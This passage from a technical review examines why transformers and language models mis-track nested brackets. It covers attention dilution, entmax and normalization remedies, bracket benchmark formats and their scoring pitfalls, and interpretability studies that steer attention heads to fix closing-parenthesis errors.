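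Liu and colleagues point out that more competing writes could explain the errors on dense strings. Sparse strings have fewer writes and the same total length, so their errors need another explanation. The researchers propose one, which they derive for a one-layer model whose position code grows steadily along the text. Its attention scores contain a term proportional to the product of two positions. Unless training sets the coefficient of this term to exactly zero, position eventually outweighs the identity of the tokens. They trained one such model on strings of length 500 and gave it a string of 834 tokens with two writes. At early positions it attended to the latest write, but at late ones its attention was concentrated on recent tokens that held no useful information, rather than diluted across the string.

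The remedies had mixed results. Penalties that pushed the heads toward sharper attention cut errors by about a factor of ten, but some of the sharpened heads attended to the wrong write. Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense strings worked best, and 6 of 25 such runs had no detectable errors. Since the architecture was unchanged, the usual errors were at least partly failures of learning.

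### A million tokens of documents

The most detailed recent case for dilution comes from document retrieval. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and a question, then write the four-digit code of the document that answers it. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or roughly a million tokens.

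The table gives results on MS MARCO, a set of search questions. The comparison system is a dense retriever built on the same base model. It turns each document into a vector separately and never spreads attention over the collection.

| Documents | Correct, ordinary softmax | Share of layer 19's attention output from the right document | Correct, length-aware softmax | Correct, dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
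| 500 | 95.8% | 0.91 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 0.74 | 74.5% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 0.19 | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 0.06 | 33.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 16.5% | 20.2% |

The model determines the first digit of its answer at layer 19. As the document collection grew, that layer's output shrank by only about 36%, but almost none of the output still came from the right document.

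Most of the fall in accuracy, however, also occurs in the dense retriever, which has no attention across documents to dilute. Larger collections contain more documents that resemble the right one, so the task gets harder. At 1,000 documents the two systems score the same. Dilution can explain only the gap that opens between them beyond that size, which at 10,000 documents is 20 points out of a fall of 96. The same caution applies to Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model not trained on the task, whose accuracy fell from 95.0% to 16.2% over the same range.

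HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on several documents, gives clearer evidence. With 10,000 documents, the dense retriever still scored 79.5%, but the model with ordinary softmax scored 0.5%. When Gollapudi and colleagues used the scores in layer 16 to select 256 documents and hid the rest from the later layers, accuracy rose to 78.5%. The right document must usually have been among those 256, so the information was available in the middle of the network, and competition in the later layers kept the model from using it.

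The attention scores also ranked documents less accurately as more were added, and a sharper softmax cannot fix this because it doesn't change the ranking. On MS MARCO, at least one head in layer 19 ranked the right document first for 98% of questions with 500 documents, but for only 8% with 10,000.

### Length-aware softmax and entmax

Length-aware softmax multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input size, as Chiang and Cholak did in their small models. The version that Gollapudi and colleagues used, called SSMax, multiplies them by s ln N, where s is a learned constant and N is the number of documents. If the right document leads each of its N competitors by Δ, its weight becomes

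1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ)).

With sΔ = 1.2, this weight is 86% among 10,000 competitors and 94% among a million. With sΔ = 0.8, it is 14% and 6% respectively. The method therefore stops dilution only if the original lead is large enough. In the MS MARCO test with 10,000 documents, the method raised the right document's weight in layer 19 from 0.18% to only 1.9%. Accuracy still rose from 0.2% to 16.5%, so a small weight can be enough in practice too.

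Entmax, an alternative to softmax, computes a threshold from the tokens' scores and gives a weight of exactly zero to any token that scores below it. For example, if two tokens have scores of 3 and 2.5, a common setting of entmax (α = 1.5) gives them weights of 67% and 33%. Adding 1,000 tokens with a score of 0 doesn't change these weights, because the new tokens fall below the threshold. Under softmax, the same addition cuts the first token's weight from 62% to 2%.

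Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, compared these methods with their ASEntmax, a version of entmax in which each head learns how to rescale its scores as the text grows. They trained small models on synthetic tasks with 64 tokens, and models of 420 million parameters on ordinary text with 2,048 tokens.

| Task | Training length | Test length | Softmax | SSMax | ASEntmax |
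|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up values by key | 64 | 65,536 | 3.0% | 26.7% | 95.3% |
| Copy a sequence | 64 | 4,096 | 85.5% | 95.8% | 86.6% |
| Reverse a sequence | 64 | 128 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Reverse a sequence | 64 | 512 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.7% |
| Find a hidden item, simple version | 2,048 | 16,000 | 0.8% | 75.2% | 97.4% |
| Find a hidden item, harder version | 2,048 | 8,000 | 0.0% | 14.8% | 25.4% |

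Exact zeros were not enough by themselves. Entmax without the learned rescaling scored only 1.2% on the simple hidden-item test at 16,000 tokens.

Reversal is the closest of these tasks to closing brackets, because closers match the types of the openers in reverse order, as when `]}]` closes `[{[`. Dilution alone is unlikely to explain why softmax fails completely at 128 tokens, since doubling the length adds only 0.7 to the gap a head needs. One wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, and reversal also depends on using positions that training did not include, so ASEntmax may have helped with more than dilution.

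### Normalizing after attention

Post-normalization rescales the vector after attention has added its output, without changing the softmax. Many current transformers instead use pre-normalization, which rescales only the input to each layer. In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026) compare the two on a task in which the model must give equal probability to every token that has not yet appeared. They prove that a simple model with even attention can solve the task at any length, but with a shrinking margin between the scores of right and wrong tokens. If those scores differ by C at lengths 1 and 2, then under a further condition the guaranteed margin at length s is 2C/s. The model still ranks the tokens correctly, so rescaling can recover the lost margin.

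With a vocabulary of nine tokens, every design that normalized after attention handled longer inputs once the training sequences had at least three tokens.

Zsámboki and colleagues also tested nested brackets, which the retrieval study and the entmax comparison did not. They trained 100 two-layer transformers on strings with 8 bracket types, up to 10 levels of nesting and lengths up to 700, then tested them on longer strings. Designs that normalized after attention gave more accurate next-token probabilities than pre-normalization designs. In further tests with other numbers of bracket types and nesting levels, normalizing both before and after each layer worked best.

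The measure covers every possible next token, including openers and the end of the text, so it does not show how often the models chose the wrong closer. The improvement also does not prove that dilution was the problem, since normalization affects training in other ways. The claim that dilution causes bracket errors in large language models is still an inference from retrieval tasks and small models.

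### Finding the last unmatched opener

That inference is uncertain because finding the right opener takes more than retrieval. In most retrieval tests, the question shares a key or some meaning with the item to find, but a closing bracket offers no such clue. The model has to find the most recent opener that is still open, and other openers may be the same token. In `([][][][]`, the right opener is the oldest of five, so a head that looks for the latest opener fails. The flip-flop task does not test this, because the latest write is always the right one.

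Friedman and colleagues found that small models can learn this search at familiar lengths. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), models with the same number of layers and heads reached 98.2% to 100% accuracy on distant brackets in strings like those used for training.

The two-step design from the previous section needs even attention in the head that computes the depth and sharp attention in the head that looks up the opener. Sharpening every head would help the lookup but would exaggerate any unevenness in the depth head's attention. A separate learned rescaling for each head could avoid this conflict.

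Finding the latest of several openers at the same depth can also be harder than the logarithm in the bound suggests. Suppose a head adds a recency bonus that rises evenly from 0 to 10 over 10,000 tokens. The bonuses for two openers 20 tokens apart then differ by only 0.02, so the later one gets 2% more weight. To keep that difference fixed, the range of the bonus must grow in proportion to the length. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* similarly adapts its hard-attention construction to soft attention by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows in proportion to n log(nD).

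A fixed penalty for each token of distance avoids this problem but can penalize distant openers too heavily. At 0.1 per token, the penalties on two openers 20 tokens apart differ by 2 points, which is more than enough to tell them apart. But the opening bracket of an array of 500 numbers has lost about 100 points by the time the array ends, so nearby commas could outscore it.

A model doesn't need to reduce its attention to closed pairs if their contributions cancel. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* describes a training penalty based on this idea. The penalty applies when adding a block of matched brackets to the front of a string changes the model's predictions. Models trained with the penalty were more accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length.

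If dilution causes bracket errors, a long run of closed pairs between an opener and its closer should cause more errors than a long run of numbers at the same depth and distance. A model can project out numbers and commas, but it needs the information that other brackets carry. Dilution poorly explains bracket errors in one-line prompts, since even a gap of 5.69, the average spread in the smaller Gemma model, allows one token among 30 to receive 91% of the weight. It also poorly explains list-counting errors that do not grow steadily with length.

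## Bracket tests on pretrained language models

Pretrained language models learn from general text rather than bracket strings, so researchers describe the task in a prompt and score the model's response. The score therefore depends on whether the model can follow the instructions, keep its place in the string and write its answer in the required form, as well as track brackets.

### Four ways to ask about brackets

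The string `[({})]` can serve as a test item in at least four formats.

| Format | Text in the prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the missing closers | `[({}` | `)]` |
| Judge whether the string is balanced | `[({})]` | True |
| Give the closer due after every bracket | `[({})]` | `]` `)` `}` `)` `]` and then `*`, meaning that nothing is open |
| Give the legal next tokens at every position | `[({})]` | Seven sets, of which the fourth is any opener or `}` |

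The Dyck tasks in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* and in BIG-bench, a collaborative benchmark from 2022, use the first format. This format is the most similar to finishing a JSON text, but it tests the model at only one point in each string. The last two formats test the model after every bracket but require a much longer answer.

These choices can change the score even if the model's ability stays the same. Suppose a model correctly identifies the innermost open bracket 99% of the time, with independent errors, as it processes a string of 256 brackets with at most 19 open at once.

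| Format | What counts as correct | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Closer after every bracket | Each position separately | 99% |
| Complete 19 missing closers | The whole answer | 83% |
| Judge the balance | The verdict, if any slip turns it into a coin toss | 54% |
| Legal next tokens | All 257 sets together | 8% |

Scores from different formats therefore cannot be compared, and a model that is nearly always right about single brackets can still get a low score.

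In a 2024 bracket test, the error rate passed 50% at about 14 characters for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and at about 194 characters for Google's Gemma. If each character is an independent step, these lengths correspond to per-character accuracies of 95.2% and 99.6%.

### Legal next tokens

Altabaa and colleagues gave their bracket tasks to small transformers trained from scratch and to five pretrained models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They switched off reasoning, the text that some models generate before answering, because the theories being tested describe a single pass through the network. Each prompt defined the task in words, gave three solved examples of 12 bracket pairs and ended with a new string. The new strings had 8 to 128 pairs and one or two bracket types, and their depth was limited to 4, limited to 8 or unlimited. There were 128 strings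 at each of eight sizes.

The researchers called a task easy if any one model got at least 90% of the strings right at 128 pairs. Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 both came out hard, with a depth limit and without one. (They did not run Gemini on Dyck-2 with a limit.)

A limit on what transformers can represent probably does not explain the failures on shallow strings. The four-layer models that Altabaa and colleagues trained from scratch solved strings of up to 256 pairs with a depth limit of 4, under equally strict scoring. But those models had an easier way to answer, because they output one set at each bracket as they read it, so each set is already matched to its bracket. A pretrained language model reads the whole string first, then writes up to 257 sets in a row and has to work out which bracket it has reached for each one. It could follow the nesting correctly and still attach a set to the wrong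 position.

This is plausible because, without reasoning, none of the five models could reliably return the symbol at a given position in a list of 128 symbols, a separate task with no nesting.

The model must also keep track of open structure in its answer, which is a JSON object containing an array of smaller arrays. The outer array must have exactly one more entry than the string has brackets, and the researchers counted invalid JSON as wrong. A model could therefore follow the string correctly and still fail because of one missing bracket or extra entry in its answer.

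The model can see what comes next in the string, which makes the task easier. The prompt's instruction is to judge each prefix on its own, but if the next bracket is a `)`, then `)` must be the legal closer. Half of all brackets are closers, so without a depth limit a model can copy about half of the sets from the string. At 128 pairs, that leaves 127 sets for which it must track what is open. To get 90% of such strings right, it would need about 99.92% accuracy on each of these sets. With a depth limit, it must also detect when the limit is reached.

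GPT-5 was the only model the researchers also ran with reasoning, at medium effort. With reasoning, it solved most of the other tasks at up to 128 symbols, bits or graph nodes, including returning a symbol from a given position. It still failed on Dyck, binary addition and one task that combines three retrieved bits. Altabaa and colleagues think the answer format probably caused the Dyck failures. Running out of tokens is a less likely cause, because it was mainly a problem in binary addition.

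Their suspicion fits the success on the other tasks, most of which need only a one-word answer. Binary addition also requires a long answer with no mistakes. Confirming the suspicion would require testing the same model on the same strings with a shorter answer format.

### Balance judgments on up to 500 brackets

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) gave a bracket task to five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family. These are smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model reasoned in writing and then gave a one-word answer, True or False, on whether a string with three bracket types was properly closed and nested. The researchers used 100 strings at each of 12 lengths, from 2 to 500 brackets, and repeated the test at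 three sampling temperatures. (A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common.) They stopped any output at 75,000 tokens and counted unfinished reasoning as a wrong answer.

They modeled the chance of a correct answer on a string of n brackets as

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) e^(−n/ν).

Here p₀ is the curve's accuracy at length zero, and p∞ is the accuracy it approaches on very long strings. The decay scale ν is the number of brackets over which the gap between the accuracy and p∞ shrinks to 37% of its size. A model with a larger ν can handle longer strings.

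Laber and colleagues fitted two versions of the formula, one in which all five models share the same floor p∞ and one in which each model has its own. These are the average estimates of ν for the bracket task.

| Floor | Temperature | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.4 | 24 | 54 | 244 | 161 | 299 |
| Shared | 0.6 | 32 | 62 | 390 | 302 | 362 |
| Shared | 0.8 | 8 | 25 | 44 | 85 | 66 |
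| Separate | 0.4 | 22 | 44 | 45 | 60 | 61 |
| Separate | 0.6 | 27 | 42 | 39 | 45 | 34 |
| Separate | 0.8 | 12 | 26 | 27 | 45 | 32 |

At temperature 0.6, the setting recommended for these models, the two versions give the 14-billion-parameter model very different decay scales, 390 brackets and 39. The version with separate floors is more believable for brackets because it predicted held-out results better at all three temperatures. At temperature 0.6, it scored −187 on the researchers' measure, where higher is better, compared with −319 for the shared version.

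The floors differ because the models fail in different ways. On long strings, the larger models level off near 50% correct, the rate expected from guessing. The smaller ones fall to nearly zero because they often give no answer. A single shared floor cannot fit both groups, and it can make a model that levels off at 50% look like one that is still declining slowly. This probably explains the very large values in the shared-floor version.

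The paper's main finding is that larger models can solve larger problems, with diminishing returns. The evidence for this is weaker for brackets than for addition. With separate floors at temperature 0.6, doubling a model's size raises ν by about 5%, and the 95% credible interval includes zero. At 0.4, the gain is about 20% per doubling, and the interval lies just above zero. Larger models may be better mainly at finishing with an answer, even if it is a guess.

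For the 32-billion-parameter model at the recommended temperature, ν is 45. If its accuracy starts at 100% and levels off at 50%, the formula gives 66% on strings of 50 brackets, 55% on strings of 100 and 51% on strings of 200. (The starting value and the floor are round numbers chosen for illustration.)

Constant accuracy per bracket would also produce an exponential decline, as in the compounding formula in the introduction. A decay scale of 45 corresponds to about 97.8% accuracy per bracket. The results therefore do not show that the model gets worse at each bracket as the string grows. They do not rule it out either, because Laber and colleagues chose the exponential form in advance and compared only two versions of it.

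With separate floors, every model had a smaller ν at temperature 0.8 than at 0.4, and the largest model's ν fell from 61 to 32. Some errors may therefore begin when sampling picks an unlikely token in the middle of the reasoning. The evidence is limited because the floors could also change with temperature, and the smallest model did best at 0.6.

#### What the unbalanced strings left out

Laber and colleagues made each unbalanced string by deleting one bracket from a balanced one. Every unbalanced string therefore has an odd number of brackets, so a model could answer correctly by checking whether the count is odd, without tracking the nesting. The researchers recognized this shortcut and looked for signs of it. Nearly all outputs of the larger models contained the word "stack", and the outputs the researchers read did use one. Accuracy also fell to chance on long strings, which suggests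 that the models were not using the shortcut successfully.

The test makes unbalanced strings by deleting a bracket, which always leaves one extra opener or closer, so a simple count is enough to find the fault. It has no strings like `([)]`, in which the numbers match but the order is wrong. The test can show that a model fails to judge balance, but a high score would not show that the model remembers the type of each open bracket.

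### The closer due after every bracket

Bracket types matter much more in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues, 2026), which used Dyck-(30,5) strings. These have 30 bracket types and at most five levels of nesting. After every bracket, the model had to give the closing bracket due next, or `*` if nothing was open.

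The paper is mainly about a recurrent network that updates its internal state several times for each bracket and carries that state forward. For comparison, the researchers tested Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Thinking. They explained the stack algorithm in the prompt and told the models to simulate it step by step. They disabled external tools such as Python, so the models had to do all the work in their own text.

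The test strings follow the pattern from Hahn's proof, starting with a few openers and then repeating one closed pair, as in `[()()()()`. In this example, the correct answer after each `(` is `)`, the partner of the last bracket. After each `)`, the correct answer is `]`, so the model has to keep track of the bracket still open from the start.

A model that always matches the latest opener but has forgotten the outer one would score 50% on such strings, because it gets every second position right. Random guessing among 30 types would give about 3%.

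The accuracy of the three commercial models fell rapidly as the strings grew. Takashiro and colleagues could test them reliably only up to roughly 1,000 brackets, because the reasoning used much of the allowed output. As of November 2025, the output limit was 32,000 tokens for Claude and 64,000 for the other two. For a string of 1,000 brackets, that is 32 or 64 tokens per bracket, including both the reasoning and the answer.

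The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 random strings of at most 40 brackets. It stayed accurate at greater lengths than the commercial models, but its accuracy had fallen to about 50% at 20,480 brackets. Their recurrent network, trained on strings of the same length, kept about 80% accuracy up to 100,000 brackets. If it got all the easy positions right, it identified the outer bracket correctly about 60% of the time.

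This comparison doesn't show which models track brackets best, because the fine-tuned models had practiced the task and the commercial models had only instructions. The recurrent network also gives each answer as the bracket arrives, while the commercial models had to write out the whole answer string. If a commercial model skips one position in an alternating answer like `)])])]`, every later symbol is shifted and counts as wrong. A steep fall in accuracy could therefore come from losing count of positions, as in the test by Altabaa and colleagues.

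The result for the fine-tuned Qwen model is more informative about the causes. Accuracy would fall to 50% if the model lost track of the distant opener but still read the nearby one. Attention dilution would cause this, since thousands of closed pairs compete with the distant opener for attention. Positions far beyond those in the fine-tuning data could also cause it. The repeated pattern was also new to the model, which had been fine-tuned on random strings.

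### Written-out reasoning and code

Reasoning should help with brackets in principle, because a model that writes down the stack no longer has to recover it from the whole string. For `[({})]`, it could write

`[`, `[(`, `[({`, `[(`, `[`, empty.

Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bracket. The model does not need one layer per level of nesting, and never has to search the original string for an opening bracket.

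The procedure Laber and colleagues used to generate strings produces about 85 levels of nesting in a string of 500 brackets. Writing out the full stack at every step for such a string would take about 21,000 bracket symbols. According to their fit, the 32-billion-parameter model's correct answers averaged only about 12,000 tokens at that length. Unless the tokenizer combines several brackets into one token, the model was not writing out the full stack at every step.

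A model can save space by writing only the changes to the stack. It then has to search its earlier output for the opener now on top, which writing out the full stack was meant to avoid. In this test, when the string length doubled, the average length of a correct output rose by only about half. Some of this slow growth may come from lucky guesses, which count as correct however little reasoning came before them.

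*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader benchmark that tests whether models can carry out such procedures step by step. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts formal languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognize them. Regular languages need a fixed amount, and context-free languages need a stack. The two higher levels need a memory tape, which is limited in size at one level and unlimited at the other. Nested brackets with unlimited depth are context-free, but a depth limit makes them regular. Of the benchmark's 115 tasks, 24 are regular and 44 are context-free. Some tasks require the model to decide whether a string belongs to a language, and others to produce a string that does. The model has to show its working as well as give the final result.

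Performance fell with each higher level of the hierarchy. Dong and colleagues analyzed the failures and found that models could not manage deep recursion or keep track of a state over long distances, and that these problems were more prominent at the higher levels. They call this a core inability. However, they report that accuracy kept improving as models used more computation on their answers, with no hard ceiling. They conclude that the models are limited by inefficiency rather than by an absolute bound, and that reliable performance would require a prohibitive amount of computation.

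This conclusion is compatible with the other bracket tests. Errors compound over a long procedure, and extra computation can prevent or repair some of them, so a model's failure with one token budget is weak evidence of a limit on what it can represent.

A model that can run code can instead check a bracket string with a program of about ten lines that uses a stack and reads the string once. Dong and colleagues found that ordinary programs were orders of magnitude more efficient than language models, even on tasks that the models solved. With a code tool, a bracket test would mostly measure whether the model writes the right program and copies the string into it correctly. That ability is useful, but testing it shows little about how the model tracks open structure when it writes JSON directly.

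The newest model in the first three studies, GPT-5.4 mini, dates from March 2026, and Altabaa and colleagues ran it only without reasoning. The three studies' results may not hold for later models, particularly those with larger reasoning budgets.

### Which tests separate depth from length

How researchers generate their strings determines whether depth stays fixed as length increases. For strings with no depth limit, this table lists approximate average depths calculated from the sampling procedures.

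| Test | Length in symbols | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next tokens, with a depth limit | 16 to 256 | At most 4 or 8 |
| Legal next tokens, no limit | 16 to 256 | Rises from about 4 to about 19 |
| Balance judgments | 2 to 500 | Rises from 1 to about 85 |
| Closer after every bracket | Up to 20,480 for a language model | At most 5 |
| Strings of n a's followed by n b's | 2n | Rises with n |

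Only Altabaa and colleagues varied the depth limit at a fixed length, which makes it possible to test whether the same model does worse on 64 deeply nested pairs than on 64 shallow ones. However, the grades don't show this, because they depend on performance at 128 pairs, where no model passed with or without a limit. A model that solves shallow strings up to 96 pairs gets the same grade as one that fails at 8. The comparison is also complicated at smaller sizes, because a depth limit both makes the strings shallower and adds the rule about when another opener is illegal.

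The test by Takashiro and colleagues caps depth at five while length grows, so deeper nesting cannot explain its results. The results cannot be attributed to length alone either, because each new pair in a string like `[()()()()` also increases the distance to the outer opener and the number of other openers the model must distinguish it from.

In the last row, the first a is like the outermost opener in a string such as `((()))`. Dong and colleagues use this language as an example of their tasks, whose difficulty they adjust through parameters such as string length or recursion depth. Increasing n makes the string both longer and more deeply nested, so a failure at large n could fit either of the two categories in their failure analysis, deep recursion or long-distance state.

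Depth and length are most closely tied in the balance judgments. Laber and colleagues generated an opener 60% of the time until they had placed all the string's openers, then closed everything still open. The maximum depth therefore rises by about one level for every six brackets, and a string of 500 ends with a run of about 85 closers. Their decay scale measures the combined effect of more brackets, deeper nesting and longer runs of closers, so it is not a length at which JSON would start to break. A 50-bracket string in their test has about 10 levels, whereas a JSON list of 24 small objects has 50 brackets but only two levels.

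## Inside models that close the wrong number of brackets

A model that writes too few closing brackets may have lost count, or it may hold the right count internally and still write the wrong token. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, looked inside seven open models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters as they finished a short line of Python. They concluded that some parts of the network usually had the right answer, but other parts outweighed them.

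### One choice among four tokens

Each prompt has a comment that states the goal, followed by an unfinished line of code. The number is random, between 100 and 999.

| Closers due | Comment | Unfinished code | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `#print the string 454` | `print(454` | `)` |
| 2 | `#print the string 454` | `print(str(454` | `))` |
| 3 | `#print the string 454` | `print(str(str(454` | `)))` |
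| 4 | `#print the string 454` | `print(str(str(str(454` | `))))` |

The comment removes an ambiguity. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025), an earlier study of one of the seven models, found that without a comment a model could reasonably continue such a line with more digits.

All seven tokenizers have a single token for each run of one, two, three or four closing parentheses, and they split longer runs into several of these tokens. A run of four in the training text is therefore normally the single token `))))`, and `)))` should rarely be followed by another `)`. Once a model writes `)))`, it is in effect limited to three closers. Rai and colleagues observed that models that start with too short a token hardly ever reach the right total.

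Merged tokens make the task harder in one respect, because the model has to get the whole count of closing brackets right in one prediction. If every closing bracket were a separate token, the model would only have to determine at each step whether anything was still open.

Rai and colleagues made 150 test prompts for each number of closers and used greedy decoding.

| Model | One closer | Two | Three | Four |
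|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Choosing at random among the four tokens would score 25%, so a model that scores 0% consistently ranks a wrong token above the correct one. Model size alone does not explain the errors, since GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, never got the three-closer case right, while GPT-2 Medium nearly always did.

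Attention dilution over a long context cannot be the cause, because the prompts are about 20 tokens long. Going from one closing bracket to four adds only about six tokens to the prompt, yet the GPT-2 models' accuracy falls from 100% to zero.

### When three closers are harder than four

Miller and colleagues found a different order of difficulty in CodeLlama-7b. They used 168 prompts with 2 to 12 opening parentheses and a mix of function calls, including `list(` and `set(` as well as `str(`. The model correctly completed all 56 prompts that needed two closing parentheses, 64 of the 84 that needed three, and all 28 that needed four.

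The prompts explain this odd result. When the tokenizer would split a run of closing parentheses into several tokens, the researchers put all but the last token in the prompt and tested only the last one. A prompt could therefore have eleven opening parentheses and eight closing ones, which left three to write. All 20 failures came from prompts with nine to eleven opening parentheses, and no prompt that left four closing parentheses to write had more than eight opening ones.

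Miller and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble counting many openers, counting the closers already present, and subtracting the second count from the first. Their prompts do not isolate the subtraction, because prompts with more openers are also longer. The number of closers still due is also a poor measure of difficulty by itself. In the later template, where nothing has been closed yet, CodeLlama does slightly worse when four closers are due than when three are.

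### What each component adds to a token's score

The final vector in the residual stream is a sum of the outputs of all attention heads and feedforward neurons, plus the original token embedding. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of this vector with a fixed vector for that token. Apart from a final normalization, the score is therefore also a sum:

score of token t = Σ (output of component c) · (vector of token t).

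Each term is one component's direct contribution. Computing these terms separately is an application of the logit lens, which projects internal vectors onto the vocabulary. Rai and colleagues counted a component as correct on a prompt if it scored the right token at least as high as each of the other three closing tokens.

A component that always favors `))` is correct on every prompt that needs two closers and wrong on all the others, so high accuracy on a single task is not evidence that it counts. Miller and colleagues found such a head in CodeLlama, L27H24 (head 24 in layer 27). It attends to the right place in the prompt but favors two closers regardless of how many are needed, so it helps when the answer is two and hurts when the answer is three or four.

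Few heads work across tasks. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 reached 70% accuracy on one of the four tasks, six on two tasks, none on three and only one on all four. That head, L30H0, was almost always correct on every task, while the full model averaged 96%.

The comparison slightly favors the head, which has to rank the right token above only three others, while the model has to rank it above the rest of its vocabulary. Even so, CodeLlama failed on 13% of the four-closer prompts, and on most of those L30H0 had probably ranked the right token first. The contrast is sharper in GPT-2 XL, where head L30H16 was at least 70% accurate at one, two and three closers, but the model scored 0% at three.

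Rai and colleagues report that L30H0 attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open, while Miller and colleagues describe the same head as attending to the innermost open call. The two descriptions agree if "first" means the first one reached when reading back from the end of the prompt. This reading also fits the way transformers work, because a token's vector can contain information only about that token and earlier ones. The vector at the innermost `str` can therefore contain information about how many `str` calls there are, whereas the vector at `print` cannot because `print` comes before all of them.

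CodeLlama is Llama 2 after further training on code. In Llama2-7b, head L30H0 passes the 70% mark only at two and three closers. The extra training seems to have made this existing head more general, and the model's accuracy at four closers rose from 1% to 87% during it.

#### Neurons that raise right and wrong tokens together

A feedforward neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. The vector for L19N11, neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama, gives `)` one of the ten lowest scores in the vocabulary and puts `)))` and `))))` among the 50 highest.

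When one closer is due, the coefficient averages −1.04. The negative sign reverses the ranking, so the neuron promotes `)`. When four are due, the coefficient averages 1.29 and the neuron promotes `))))`, but it also promotes `)))`. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion. They argue that one neuron can serve at most two of the four tasks because the vector's ranking has only a top and a bottom.

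They then measured how selective the components are. They counted a component as promoting a token if it gave that token at least half the highest score it gave to any token. *Recall* is how often the component promotes a token when the prompt needs it, and *precision* is how often the token is correct when the component promotes it. Half the prompts in each test needed the token being tested, so a component that always promoted it would have 100% recall and 50% precision.

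Most heads and neurons had low recall and low precision. A few had high recall, but none had high precision. The model's answer therefore comes from summing many components that raise the scores of both right and wrong closing brackets, and it is correct when the right token's score rises slightly more.

Such components may survive training because they usually help. If `))` is much more common in code than `))))`, a head that always favors `))` lowers the average prediction error even though it causes mistakes on deeply nested lines. Deep nesting seems rare in ordinary Python. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, counted open brackets in 2,000 chunks of Python functions and found only 7 of the 16 depth values the labels allowed.

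### Steering the reliable heads

If reliable heads are merely outweighed, strengthening them should correct the errors. Rai and colleagues tested this with a method called RASteer.

1. They rank the heads by the number of tasks on which each reaches 70% accuracy.
2. Among heads with the same number, they rank by the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall.
3. They multiply the output of the top heads by a constant between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen for each model on separate prompts.

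The method uses the same heads and multiplier for every prompt and at every token position, regardless of how many closing brackets the prompt needs.

Strengthening ten attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% at both three and four closers. Five heads were enough at three closers. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on all four tasks, except GPT-2 Small at four closers. Strengthening neurons instead did little, especially in the smaller models. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening 60 neurons made no difference at three closers.

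Suppose the chosen heads give the right token a lead of D points over the strongest wrong token, and the rest of the model gives that wrong token a lead of B points. The model writes the wrong token if B is greater than D. Multiplying the heads' output by α corrects the error if αD is greater than B. With D = 0.5 and B = 0.8, any multiplier above 1.6 is enough.

No multiplier exceeded 2, so the chosen heads in a repaired model must originally have supplied at least half the lead they needed. This is approximate because strengthening a head also changes the input to later layers.

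#### Effects on ordinary coding

Rai and colleagues also checked whether steering damaged other abilities. They strengthened the top 20 heads and tested three models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems.

| Model | Solved before | Solved after | Change in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 30.48% | 29.87% | 1 fewer |
| Llama2-7b | 11.58% | 17.07% | 9 more |
| Pythia-6.9b | 10.36% | 10.97% | 1 more |

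A change of one problem is too small to support a conclusion. The gain for Llama2-7b is larger, but it may not come from better bracket closing. Strengthening up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

### Interference or a missing mechanism

The best evidence for interference is that a single constant multiplier corrects prompts with different answers. The multiplier is the same whether a prompt needs three closing brackets or four, so the information that distinguishes these prompts must already be in the model. Making longer closing tokens more likely across the board would not be enough, because the models must choose `)))` on some prompts and `))))` on others, and still write `)` and `))` where those are correct.

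The repair also depends on which heads the researchers strengthen. Strengthening ten well-chosen heads brought GPT-2 Medium to about 100% accuracy at four closers. Adding five heads that matter at earlier token positions but do not act directly on the output cut accuracy to 4%, and adding ten brought it close to zero. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads gave about 100% accuracy, so the model seems to have more than one usable mechanism.

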